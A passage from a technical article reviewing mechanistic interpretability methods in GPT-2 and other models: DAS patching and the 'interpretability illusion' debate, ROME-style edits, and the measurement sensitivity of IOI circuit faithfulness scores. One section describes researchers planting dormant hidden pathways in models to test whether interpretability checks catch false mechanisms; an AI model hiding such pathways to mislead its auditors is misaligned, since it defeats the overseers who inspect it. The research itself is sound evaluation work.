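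$$h_{patched} = h_t + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_t)\,v$$

The dot product *v·h* measures how far an activation extends along *v*. The patch replaces the target's value along *v* with the source's and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. The same method works for a subspace of several directions.

Researchers can rarely guess *v*, because it can point anywhere in a space with one dimension per neuron, and an MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the direction. The researcher supplies many pairs of source and target prompts, along with the answer the model should give if one feature of the target took its value from the source. Gradient descent then adjusts *v* to make those answers more likely, while the model's weights stay frozen. Finally, the researcher tests the direction on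 new pairs and measures how often the patched model gives the intended answer, a score called interchange accuracy.

The training rewards any direction that changes the output in the right way, whether or not the model relies on it in a normal run, so a high score alone does not show that *v* carries the feature.

### Half disconnected, half dormant

A patch along *v* can change the output only if the source and target differ along *v* and a change along *v* can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues saw that *v* can get these two properties from two unrelated directions.

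MLP layers have many directions in which this can happen. Their neuron activations affect the rest of the model only through the down-projection matrix *W*, which in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 dimensions to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the space, therefore have no effect on the layer's output. They form the null space of *W*, and the dimensions perpendicular to them form its row space.

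Let *n* be a unit vector in the null space along which the two prompts differ. It is causally disconnected, because *Wn* = 0. Let *r* be a perpendicular unit vector along which both prompts have the same value, but which would push the model towards the other answer if something changed it. Such a direction is dormant. The illusory direction combines them:

$$v = \frac{n + r}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Since the prompts do not differ along *r*, only *n* contributes to the difference that the patch copies:

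$$v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\, n \cdot (h_s - h_t)$$

Putting this into the patch formula gives

$$h_{patched} = h_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[n \cdot (h_s - h_t)]\,(n + r)$$

and because *W* sends *n* to zero, the layer's output becomes

$$W h_{patched} = W h_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[n \cdot (h_s - h_t)]\,W r$$

The layer would not write the last term on either prompt. The difference along *n*, which normally has no consequences, now determines how much the layer writes along *Wr*. A patch along *n* alone would have no effect, because the down-projection removes it, and a patch along *r* alone would have no difference to copy. If *v* mixes the two at some other angle α, the factor ½ becomes cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the strongest effect should therefore find a roughly equal mixture.

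The same thing happens in a network small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies a number *x* by [1, 0, 1] to get three hidden values, [*x*, 0, *x*], and combines those with output weights [0, 2, 1]. The output is 0·*x* + 2·0 + 1·*x* = *x*, so the network copies its input. The first hidden unit doesn't affect the output because its output weight is 0, the second is always 0, and the third appears to do the copying.

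Suppose an experimenter patches from input 5 into input 1. A successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0], the disconnected unit | [5, 0, 1] | 1 |
| [0, 1, 0], the silent unit | [1, 0, 1] | 1 |
| [0, 0, 1], the copying unit | [1, 0, 5] | 5 |
| [1, 1, 0]/√2, the first two combined | [3, 2, 1] | 5 |

In the last row, the source and target have values of 5/√2 and 1/√2 along the direction, respectively. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times [1, 1, 0]/√2, which is [2, 2, 0]. The second unit, which is 0 on every real input, is now 2 and adds 4 to the output. The third unit is still 1. Someone who looked only at the output could not tell this patch from the one along the copying unit.

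### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. One prompt reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should answer "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit involved. In their account, heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream about which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and heads in later layers use it to attend to the other name and copy it. The names can appear in only two orders, so a single direction could plausibly represent their order.

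The MLP in layer 8 sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it, so it was a good place to look for a false success. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on this MLP's neuron activity and another on the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order and was meant to make the model answer "John". The test sentences used a template, names, objects and places that did not appear in training.

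The main measure was the fall in the logit difference, *LD*, between the right name and the repeated one:

$$\text{fractional decrease} = 1 - \frac{LD_{patched}}{LD_{original}}$$

A value of 100% means the patch removed the model's preference, and anything higher means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The researchers also split each direction into its null-space and row-space parts and patched along each separately. If the model really used the direction, removing the part that cannot affect the output should barely weaken the patch's effect.

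| What the patch replaces | Decrease in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

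Patching the MLP's entire activation made the model slightly more confident in the right answer, but patching just one direction removed almost half of its preference for that answer. Removing the null-space part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction's two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the derivation predicts.

The residual-stream direction behaved very differently. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions read by three name-copying heads as a stand-in for the row space. Removing the part of the direction outside those dimensions weakened the patch's effect only slightly. They also calculated, without using DAS, which direction would most shift those heads' attention between the names. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was about 0.78,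 compared with roughly 0.03 for random directions. Output along the DAS direction depended on name order only in the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal. This is strong support for the direction, because it connects the direction to the components that write it and the components that read it.

The researchers also tested whether the MLP held the name order in a larger subspace that one direction could not capture. With 100 directions, the decrease in logit difference rose to 62% and interchange accuracy to 13%. When they separated the null-space and row-space parts of those directions, so that variation in one could no longer affect the other, the figures fell to 17% and 2%. The same separation barely changed the residual-stream result.

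In the most telling control, Makelov and colleagues trained a DAS direction on the activations of an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the usual size. They patched along this direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the original direction had. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so the patch's success can't be evidence that the real layer had.

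They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream, whether or not the layer takes part in the task. Some direction affects the output because *W* can write in any direction of the residual stream. Some direction also usually separates the two cases, because the layer's input contains the feature and the nonlinearity mostly preserves the separation.

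### From a patch to an edit

In a second set of experiments, Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts from CounterFact, covering eight relations, and trained a separate direction for each pair at different layers of GPT-2 XL. For example, they tried to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by patching from a prompt about the Colosseum. The patches often worked, but the effect disappeared when the researchers kept only the row-space part of the direction or swapped the whole MLP activation.

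A patch of this kind has a counterpart in the weights. At the patched token, it changes the layer's output by

$$a = [v \cdot (h_s - h_t)]\,Wv$$

Now leave the activation alone and replace the matrix with *W'* = *W* + *ab*ᵀ, where *b* is any vector for which *b·h_t* = 1. On the target's activation, the new matrix gives

$$W'h_t = W h_t + a\,(b \cdot h_t) = W h_t + a$$

which is the same output as the patch produces. This is a rank-one edit, the kind that ROME makes. Choosing *b* to disturb other inputs as little as possible even leads to ROME's own formula, with *h_t* as the key. The match is exact only at the patched token, because an edited matrix also acts at every other token. In tests on the fact pairs, this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions.

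The converse holds only approximately. An ordinary patch often can't match a ROME edit, because *v* has length 1, which limits how much the patch can add. Makelov and colleagues therefore allowed vectors of any length and used a related intervention that replaces *h* with *h* − (*v·h*)*v*. From layer 20 to layer 35 of GPT-2 XL, this came close to ROME on all their measures. When they removed the null-space part of *v*, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

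This offers a mechanism for the result that Hase and colleagues could not fully explain. An edit can detect the Space Needle from neuron activity that the original down-projection ignores, and then write whatever leads to "Paris". This can work even if the layer never stored the landmark's city, as long as it receives information about which landmark the sentence names. Makelov and colleagues use the word "illusion" only for the inference that a successful edit reveals a stored fact, which Hase and colleagues had already rejected. They don't count the edit itself as an illusion, since an edit is meant to change the model.

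The evidence for this mechanism comes from one model. The match was judged by the rewrite score and an estimate of the overall disturbance, with no check of whether related facts changed as they should.

### The reply from Stanford

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accepted that these directions exist and are probably common, but objected to calling them illusions. In their view, a network's activations naturally vary along some directions that later computation ignores, and a good description of a distributed representation may well include them. On this view, overlap with the null space reflects the network's geometry and doesn't indicate a fault.

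Their main argument uses the toy network against its inventors. Everyone agrees that [0, 0, 1], the copying unit, is a correct answer there. But the output weights [0, 2, 1] have a null space of their own, which includes [0, −1, 2] because the two contributions cancel. The direction [0, 0, 1] is not perpendicular to it and splits into

$$[0, 0, 1] = \underbrace{[0, -0.4, 0.8]}_{\text{null space}} + \underbrace{[0, 0.4, 0.2]}_{\text{row space}}$$

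When Wu and colleagues patched from input 5 into input 1 along the row-space part alone, the output rose from 1 to 1.8. Patching along the full direction raises it to 5, so the row-space part produces 20% of the full change (0.8 out of 4). By the test that Makelov and colleagues had applied to GPT-2, the copying unit counts as an illusion.

The 20% depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the row-space part at its reduced length, whereas by their own account the original code scales it back to length 1. A footnote in the reply claims that rescaling would make the copying unit look even more illusory, but in this network it has the opposite effect. Patching along the rescaled vector gives hidden values of [1, 1.6, 1.8] and an output of 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, so nothing is lost.

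Even with the correction, the test fails to pick out the illusion in the toy example meant to explain it. The network's output is a single number, so its row space is a single line, and the row-space parts of [1, 1, 0]/√2 and the correct direction both lie on it. After rescaling, the two parts are the same vector, so both give 5. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one.

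Makelov and colleagues had partly anticipated this. In an appendix, they rotated the axes of the hidden layer so that [1, 1, 0]/√2 became the unit that copies the input, one of the other two units was disconnected, and the other was dormant. Wu and colleagues describe the network as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, which copies the input in two equally valid ways. In a linear network with no preferred axes, there is no reason to choose between them.

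The reply also disputes the evidence from real models. Interchange accuracy for the single MLP directions ranged from 0.0% to 4.2%, on a task where GPT-2 small is right about 91.6% of the time. In a study of the language model Alpaca, the Stanford group had measured interchange accuracy of around 85%, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. They would have treated 4.2% as a failure to find anything, so the result would not have misled anyone using their measure.

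They argue that the logit measure can make a tiny effect look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, although the model behaves almost exactly as before. That is true, but GPT-2 small starts much further from a tie. Its average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% decrease would cut the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. That is a substantial effect from patching one direction in one layer, even if it rarely changes the top answer.

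Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Gradient descent only had to find a direction that made the model output "Rome", and that direction might not work for any other landmark. Because DAS has learned parameters, Wu and colleagues insist on training it with many examples and testing it on others, as was done in the IOI experiment.

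### The same experiment, run again

Wu and colleagues also repeated the IOI experiment with the same model and the other team's public code for generating prompts. They trained each direction on 200 pairs, which took less than a minute on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Interchange accuracy after layer 8 was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP's neuron activity, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%.

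They then tried seven locations in each layer to see where the name order appears. At layer 8, accuracy was about 11% in the residual stream entering the layer, 48% at the output of the attention heads and 69% in the residual stream leaving the layer. The attention heads therefore add most of the signal, as Wang and colleagues had said. Each head in that layer scored 0% alone. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered accuracy the most, but using only those two heads still gave less than 20%.

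At the input and output of the MLPs, accuracy stayed at 0% in every layer. This fits Makelov and colleagues' explanation. A patch on the neuron activity can use the null space of *W*, but the layer's output no longer contains that component. The difference between 4% and 0% is too small to prove much, but both teams' measurements suggest that this MLP does not carry the name order in normal use.

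The numbers held up, and the dispute is about what follows from them. The Stanford team is right about the definition. Reliance on the null space cannot by itself make a direction illusory, and the toy network shows only that two descriptions can fit the same behaviour. The team is also right that directions trained on single facts are little evidence of how GPT-2 XL represents facts in general. That criticism matters less for the link with editing, because a ROME edit also has to change only one fact.

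Makelov and colleagues have the better case on the MLP in layer 8. They admit that the layer could also be described as containing two subspaces for name order whose effects normally cancel. But the random-weights control, which Wu and colleagues do not discuss, is hard to reconcile with DAS having found something the layer had learned. The same cancellation would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, which Makelov and colleagues reasonably find unlikely.

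So a patch that changes the answer does not by itself show that the model uses the patched direction. DAS can still find a direction that the model uses, as it did in the residual stream. The two teams agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, had given feedback on the original paper and helped write parts of it, and the original paper's three authors commented on a draft of the reply.

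### Activations outside the normal range

The toy patch worked by giving a silent unit a value it never has on real inputs. Two years later, Grant, Han and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked how often interventions do something similar. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* begins with a geometric argument. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius *R* around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the normal point (*R*, 0) and the second from the normal point (0, *R*) gives (*R*, *R*), which is √2·*R* from the origin and therefore outside the range of normal activations. The same problem arises for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

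They then tested three common methods on real models: patching with the difference between two averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to use. All three moved activations away from their usual distribution, even when the patched model behaved as intended.

Grant and colleagues consider only some of these shifts a problem. They call a shift harmless if it lies in the null space of all later computation, since it then cannot affect the output, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer in a way the model normally doesn't. Which label applies depends on the claim being tested. A patch that works through an abnormal pathway can still show that a direction is enough to control the model, but not that the model normally uses it. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the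 2024 reply, so a member of the group that had rejected the word "illusion" has now also raised the concern about hidden pathways.

As a partial remedy, they added a penalty to the training of DAS that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. However, it discourages both harmless and pernicious shifts, and researchers can't use it to tell which kind has occurred.

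### Planting the wrong mechanism on purpose

To test whether anyone can tell them apart, a researcher needs cases where the answer is known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created them by planting hidden pathways in four open-weight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. One of the authors works at a Chinese financial certification body and the other at an oil and gas company. A planted unit computes

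$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

where *x* is the input to a later MLP layer and *u* is a chosen direction. ReLU turns negative values into zero. The threshold *b* is slightly above the largest value of *u·x* on any of the test prompts, so the unit stays silent on all of them and the model's answers do not change. If a patch pushes *x* past the threshold, the unit fires and can change the answer. Switching the planted units off then reveals whether a successful patch depended on them.

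In one of Liu and Chen's two tasks, the model chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". In the other, it chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models and counted the successes in which the planted units supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer. The ranges below cover three ways of connecting the planted units, all of which push individual neurons outside their normal range.

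| Model | Pronouns | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to choose which direction to patch, and it finds a planted pathway when that is easier to find than the one the model normally uses. In GPT-2 small, the natural signal for verb agreement is strong, and DAS mostly used it.

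These patches were all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended using DAS because information at the patched position can't bypass it. This removes one source of false successes, but a patch there can still cause them by driving later layers into states they never normally enter.

Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones failed as a safeguard. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it gave a higher suspicion score to a success through a planted pathway than to a genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, meaning that the false successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

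Their own test reruns the model with the patch while holding later MLP neurons within the range they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range. In a harder version, the planted signal was spread over 128 neurons that each stayed within their usual range, so only the combination was abnormal, and the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

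Experiments with planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches with standard methods depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, which supports the Stanford team's doubts about how common the problem is. Liu and Chen also tried a restricted form of DAS that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found or the strongest directions of variation in the activations. With only one of those strongest directions excluded, it still succeeded 2,232 times on Pythia-6.9B across three tasks, and none of those successes looked suspicious. The most likely explanation is that the real signal extends over more directions than the researchers had excluded.

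Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with 49 of 154 restricted DAS successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task depending on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model, and later layers may react to the test itself. The low figures elsewhere also need caution, because in models with planted pathways the same check caught 80 to 94% of the false successes that drove single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those hidden in unusual combinations.

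The 72 main GPT-2 set-ups took only two to eight minutes each on a consumer graphics card and a laptop, and the larger models needed only one data-centre card. But the results were not exactly repeatable. When Liu and Chen ran one GPT-2 set-up with the same code and settings on different hardware, the number of successes through planted pathways fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853. They therefore report averages over many set-ups, and a single DAS run in any other paper deserves the same suspicion.

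They also tried to steer DAS away from the planted pathways by penalising unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, with pathways that pushed single neurons out of range, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on the pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94 to 98% to between 87 and 89%. But when they combined the penalty with restricted DAS, which could not use the genuine direction, the success rate was still 17 to 41%, and at least 92% of those successes went through the planted units.

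## How circuit scores change with the way they are measured

Researchers who propose a circuit claim that a listed set of components carries out a whole task and that the rest of the model hardly matters for it, which is a bigger claim than one about a single direction. They usually summarize the evidence in one faithfulness score, which they get by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's performance is left. The score depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit, and outsiders with open models have measured how much the choice of method changes it.

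Most of this work concerns the circuit for the IOI task from the patching experiments, in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

### The IOI circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed that GPT-2 small follows a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name. They assigned these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each acting at particular token positions.

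They worked backwards from the output to find the heads. They took a head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names and passed it along only selected routes, such as the direct route from that head to the logits. If this lowered the model's preference for the right name, they added the head to the circuit and searched for the heads that fed into it.

| Heads | Acting at | Proposed role |
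|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Look back to the first "John" and mark the name as a repeat |
| Previous token | Word after the first "John" | Store there that "John" came just before |
| Induction | Second "John" | Use that stored information to mark the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | Last word | Read the mark and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last word | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
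| Negative name mover | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Take over if the name movers fail |

Separate evidence supports several of these roles. When the researchers fed a name through one of the three name movers, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Surprisingly, ablating all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads began to copy the name instead.

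To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other attention head with its average over sentences that have the same template but three different names. This removes the information about which name is the repeated one. The score is the share of the logit difference, *LD*, that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{LD_{circuit}}{LD_{model}} \times 100\%$$

The full model's *LD* averaged 3.56 over many prompts, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. The circuit's average *LD* was 0.46 lower, at 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's.

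The original paper already gave reasons not to rely too heavily on that figure. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head version, so a better score did not mean a more complete explanation. The team also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit is complete. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the set of heads that would produce the largest gap, the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. The circuit tests also left every MLP layer intact, although the model could not do the task when the team ablated all the MLP layers after the first.

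### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues asked how far the 87% depends on the test. They describe an ablation by six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Layers, attention heads, neurons, learned features |
| What to overwrite | A component's whole output (a node), one connection between two components (an edge), or a full path from input to output |
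| What to put there | Zeros, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt (resampling) |
| Which token positions | All of them, or only some |
| Which direction | Damage a normal run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Which set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, including the IOI paper and the work by Meng and colleagues on causal tracing, no two had made the same six measurement choices, so their scores did not measure the same quantity.

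The choice between nodes and edges matters because a circuit diagram usually includes only some of the connections between its heads. If an experimenter ablates only the heads outside the circuit, information can still pass between the heads inside it over connections that the diagram omits. Ablating the edges outside the circuit removes those connections too. Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes, so an edge test is closer to their claim.

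The direction of an intervention and the set of components it changes interact in a similar way. One experimenter might run the model on a normal prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit. Another might run it on a corrupted prompt and restore the clean activations inside the circuit. Both compare the output with the full model's and call the result faithfulness. But in the second test, clean information can leave the circuit and reach the output through the rest of the model, which the first test prevents.

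### What happened to the 87%

Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed one measurement choice at a time. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using average values for the ablation and the token positions that the circuit specifies, they got a median score well over 100%. This version best matches the original hypothesis, and they found the result concerning.

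A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does. The aim is to reproduce the model, so such a score is no better than 100%. Either the excluded parts normally weaken the preference for the right name, or the ablation itself strengthens it.

Replacing values with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, without sparing the positions listed in the circuit, also lowered the score consistently. The original team had averaged over about seven sentences per template, and the score kept rising as Miller and colleagues added more. The score was also higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first than for those in which it comes second.

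Scores for single prompts varied widely around the average. The middle half covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes arise when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If its logit difference on one prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, even though nothing unusual has happened inside the model. The ordinary spread is a more serious problem, because it shows that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores that are too high can offset scores that are too low.

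Two other published circuits showed the same sensitivity. One completes the documentation of a Python function in a small four-layer model, and its edge-level score was much better with average values than with resampled ones. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With average values throughout the model, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. With resampled values, the circuit scored 0%, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards a wrong answer. This does not count against the original authors, who were looking for where the model recalls the sport and had not claimed a complete circuit.

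### Two ways to take an average

With the ablation settled, the experimenter still has to combine the prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. One method averages the logit differences and then divides:

$$\frac{(3 + 1.5)/2}{(4 + 1)/2} = \frac{2.25}{2.5} = 90\%$$

The other computes a percentage for each sentence and then averages:

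$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1.5}{1}\right) = \frac{75\% + 150\%}{2} = 112.5\%$$

From the same four numbers, the circuit appears to fall a little short of the model under the first calculation and to overshoot it under the second. The first weights each sentence in proportion to the model's own logit difference, so here the 75% counts four times as much as the 150%: 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 150% = 90%. The second weights the sentences equally, which gives 112.5%.

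Wang and colleagues averaged before taking percentages. When Miller and colleagues took the percentages first, the IOI score rose substantially. Given the weighting above, this can happen only if the circuit tends to do relatively better on sentences where the full model is less sure. Neither method is wrong, but averaging first hides this pattern, and taking percentages first lets a few sentences where the full model is nearly tied between answers dominate the result.

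### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so a low score could mean a bad circuit or a bad test. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers that are compiled instead of trained. A compiler called Tracr translates each line of a simple program into weights, so the model's algorithm is known.

One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has two layers, and one edge runs directly from the input to the attention head in the second layer. In the program, the head uses this edge only to get each token's position.

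Even when a model's program is known exactly, there can be two correct answers to whether an edge belongs to the circuit, depending on how the experimenter overwrites it. If the edge carries token positions, overwriting it with zeros removes them and the model fails, so the edge is necessary. Overwriting it with its value from another input leaves the positions unchanged, because the third token is third in every input. The model still works, so the edge looks irrelevant.

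The ambiguity had already affected a published comparison. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues used compiled models to grade three methods that find circuits automatically. Their answer key contained the edges necessary under zero ablation, but all three methods used resampling or an approximation to it. None recovered the key completely. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges, as the third already did, and wrote a new key based on resampling. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly on both compiled models tested.

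They concluded that "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include the components that work this out. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences keeps that information, and the circuit only has to choose between the names. Zeros therefore suit a researcher studying how GPT-2 decides to produce a name, while averages suit one studying only how it chooses which name. The two methods may give different circuits.

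This explains only some of the disagreement between scores. Researchers can state how the choice between zeros and averages changes the question they are asking, but it is much harder to say how the question changes when they use 100 sentences for the average instead of seven per template.

### When both names appear twice

The proposed algorithm discards every repeated name, so it should fail if both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues had tested this on the full model by adding a short sentence that mentions Mary again, just before the one in which John gives her something. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When they added an extra "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The rise in errors matched the prediction from the circuit, but the algorithm does not explain why the model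 still chose correctly in most cases.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on 200 such sentences of each kind.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
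| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The first row nearly reproduces the published 87%. In the other rows, the full model's preference for the right name weakens, as the algorithm suggests it should, but the circuit's preference barely weakens. With three instances of "Mary" and two of "John", the circuit's preference is more than twice as strong as that of the model it is meant to explain.

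Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation. The circuit includes the heads that detect repeats only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original sentences. When "Mary" also repeats, the same heads in the full model can mark her name too, and one S-inhibition head splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". But the circuit does not include these heads at the second "Mary", so the ablation replaces that mark with an average. Only "John" remains marked, and the circuit has little chance of choosing the wrong name. The researchers call this artefact of the evaluation "S2 hacking", after the usual label for the second mention of the subject. The full model does not solve the sentence this way.

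This is an example of the problem behind scores above 100%. The edge-level scores on ordinary sentences may have had a different cause, since the researchers found no S2 hacking there.

They then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. Both new circuits contained every head in the original, and they kept 92% of its edges when "Mary" appears twice and 85% when it appears three times. The additions mainly connected the extra names to heads already in the circuit. Most heads kept their roles. The list of heads therefore carried over better than the score or the three-step algorithm, which still doesn't explain how the model picks "Mary" when both names repeat.

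### Comparing circuits with chance

Scoring a circuit as a percentage does not establish how good the circuit has to be. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tried to set a standard with three strict statistical tests.

The equivalence test asks whether the circuit outscores the full model on about half of the prompts. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the circuit passes unless the data contradict

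$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the remaining parts still varies with the full model's. If it does, those parts still contain information about the task. To test minimality, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an added edge. Removing any edge of the original circuit should have a larger effect.

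| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled by Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and documentation circuits come from toy transformers, where a complete description is easier.

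The failures in the table are less damning than they look, because the equivalence test counts how often the circuit or the model scores higher and ignores the margin. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no problem in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

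They also compared each circuit with random ones, and the results were more favourable. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model. Even a random selection that large usually leaves out something essential, so the circuit's heads and edges are not an arbitrary subset. But both circuits could be smaller, since removing about 20% of the IOI edges and about half of the greater-than edges had little effect on faithfulness.

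Shi and colleagues found that ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating only the IOI circuit when they replaced the ablated activations with values from a similar prompt. This anomaly disappeared when they used zeros instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

The rechecks make the IOI account less definite but don't refute it. The published 87% can be reproduced with a method close to the original, and other evidence still supports the main heads' roles. But the figure depends on how it is measured as well as on the circuit, and the three steps don't fully describe how GPT-2 small chooses a name. The heads also remain a standard point of reference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, cites the name movers and S-inhibition heads as the existing account of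 the task.

### How much a circuit changes with the sample

The IOI team assembled its circuit by hand. Newer circuits often come from software that scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so researchers can also recheck them by rerunning the software on slightly different data.

Patching each edge separately takes too long in most models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect instead. It multiplies the difference between an edge's activations on two prompts by the gradient, which indicates how fast the output measure changes with that activation:

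$$\text{score} \approx (a_{clean} - a_{corrupted}) \cdot \nabla L$$

This assumes that the output changes linearly between the two prompts. EAP-IG refines the method by averaging the gradient over several points between them. The software then averages each edge's score over the dataset and selects a circuit.

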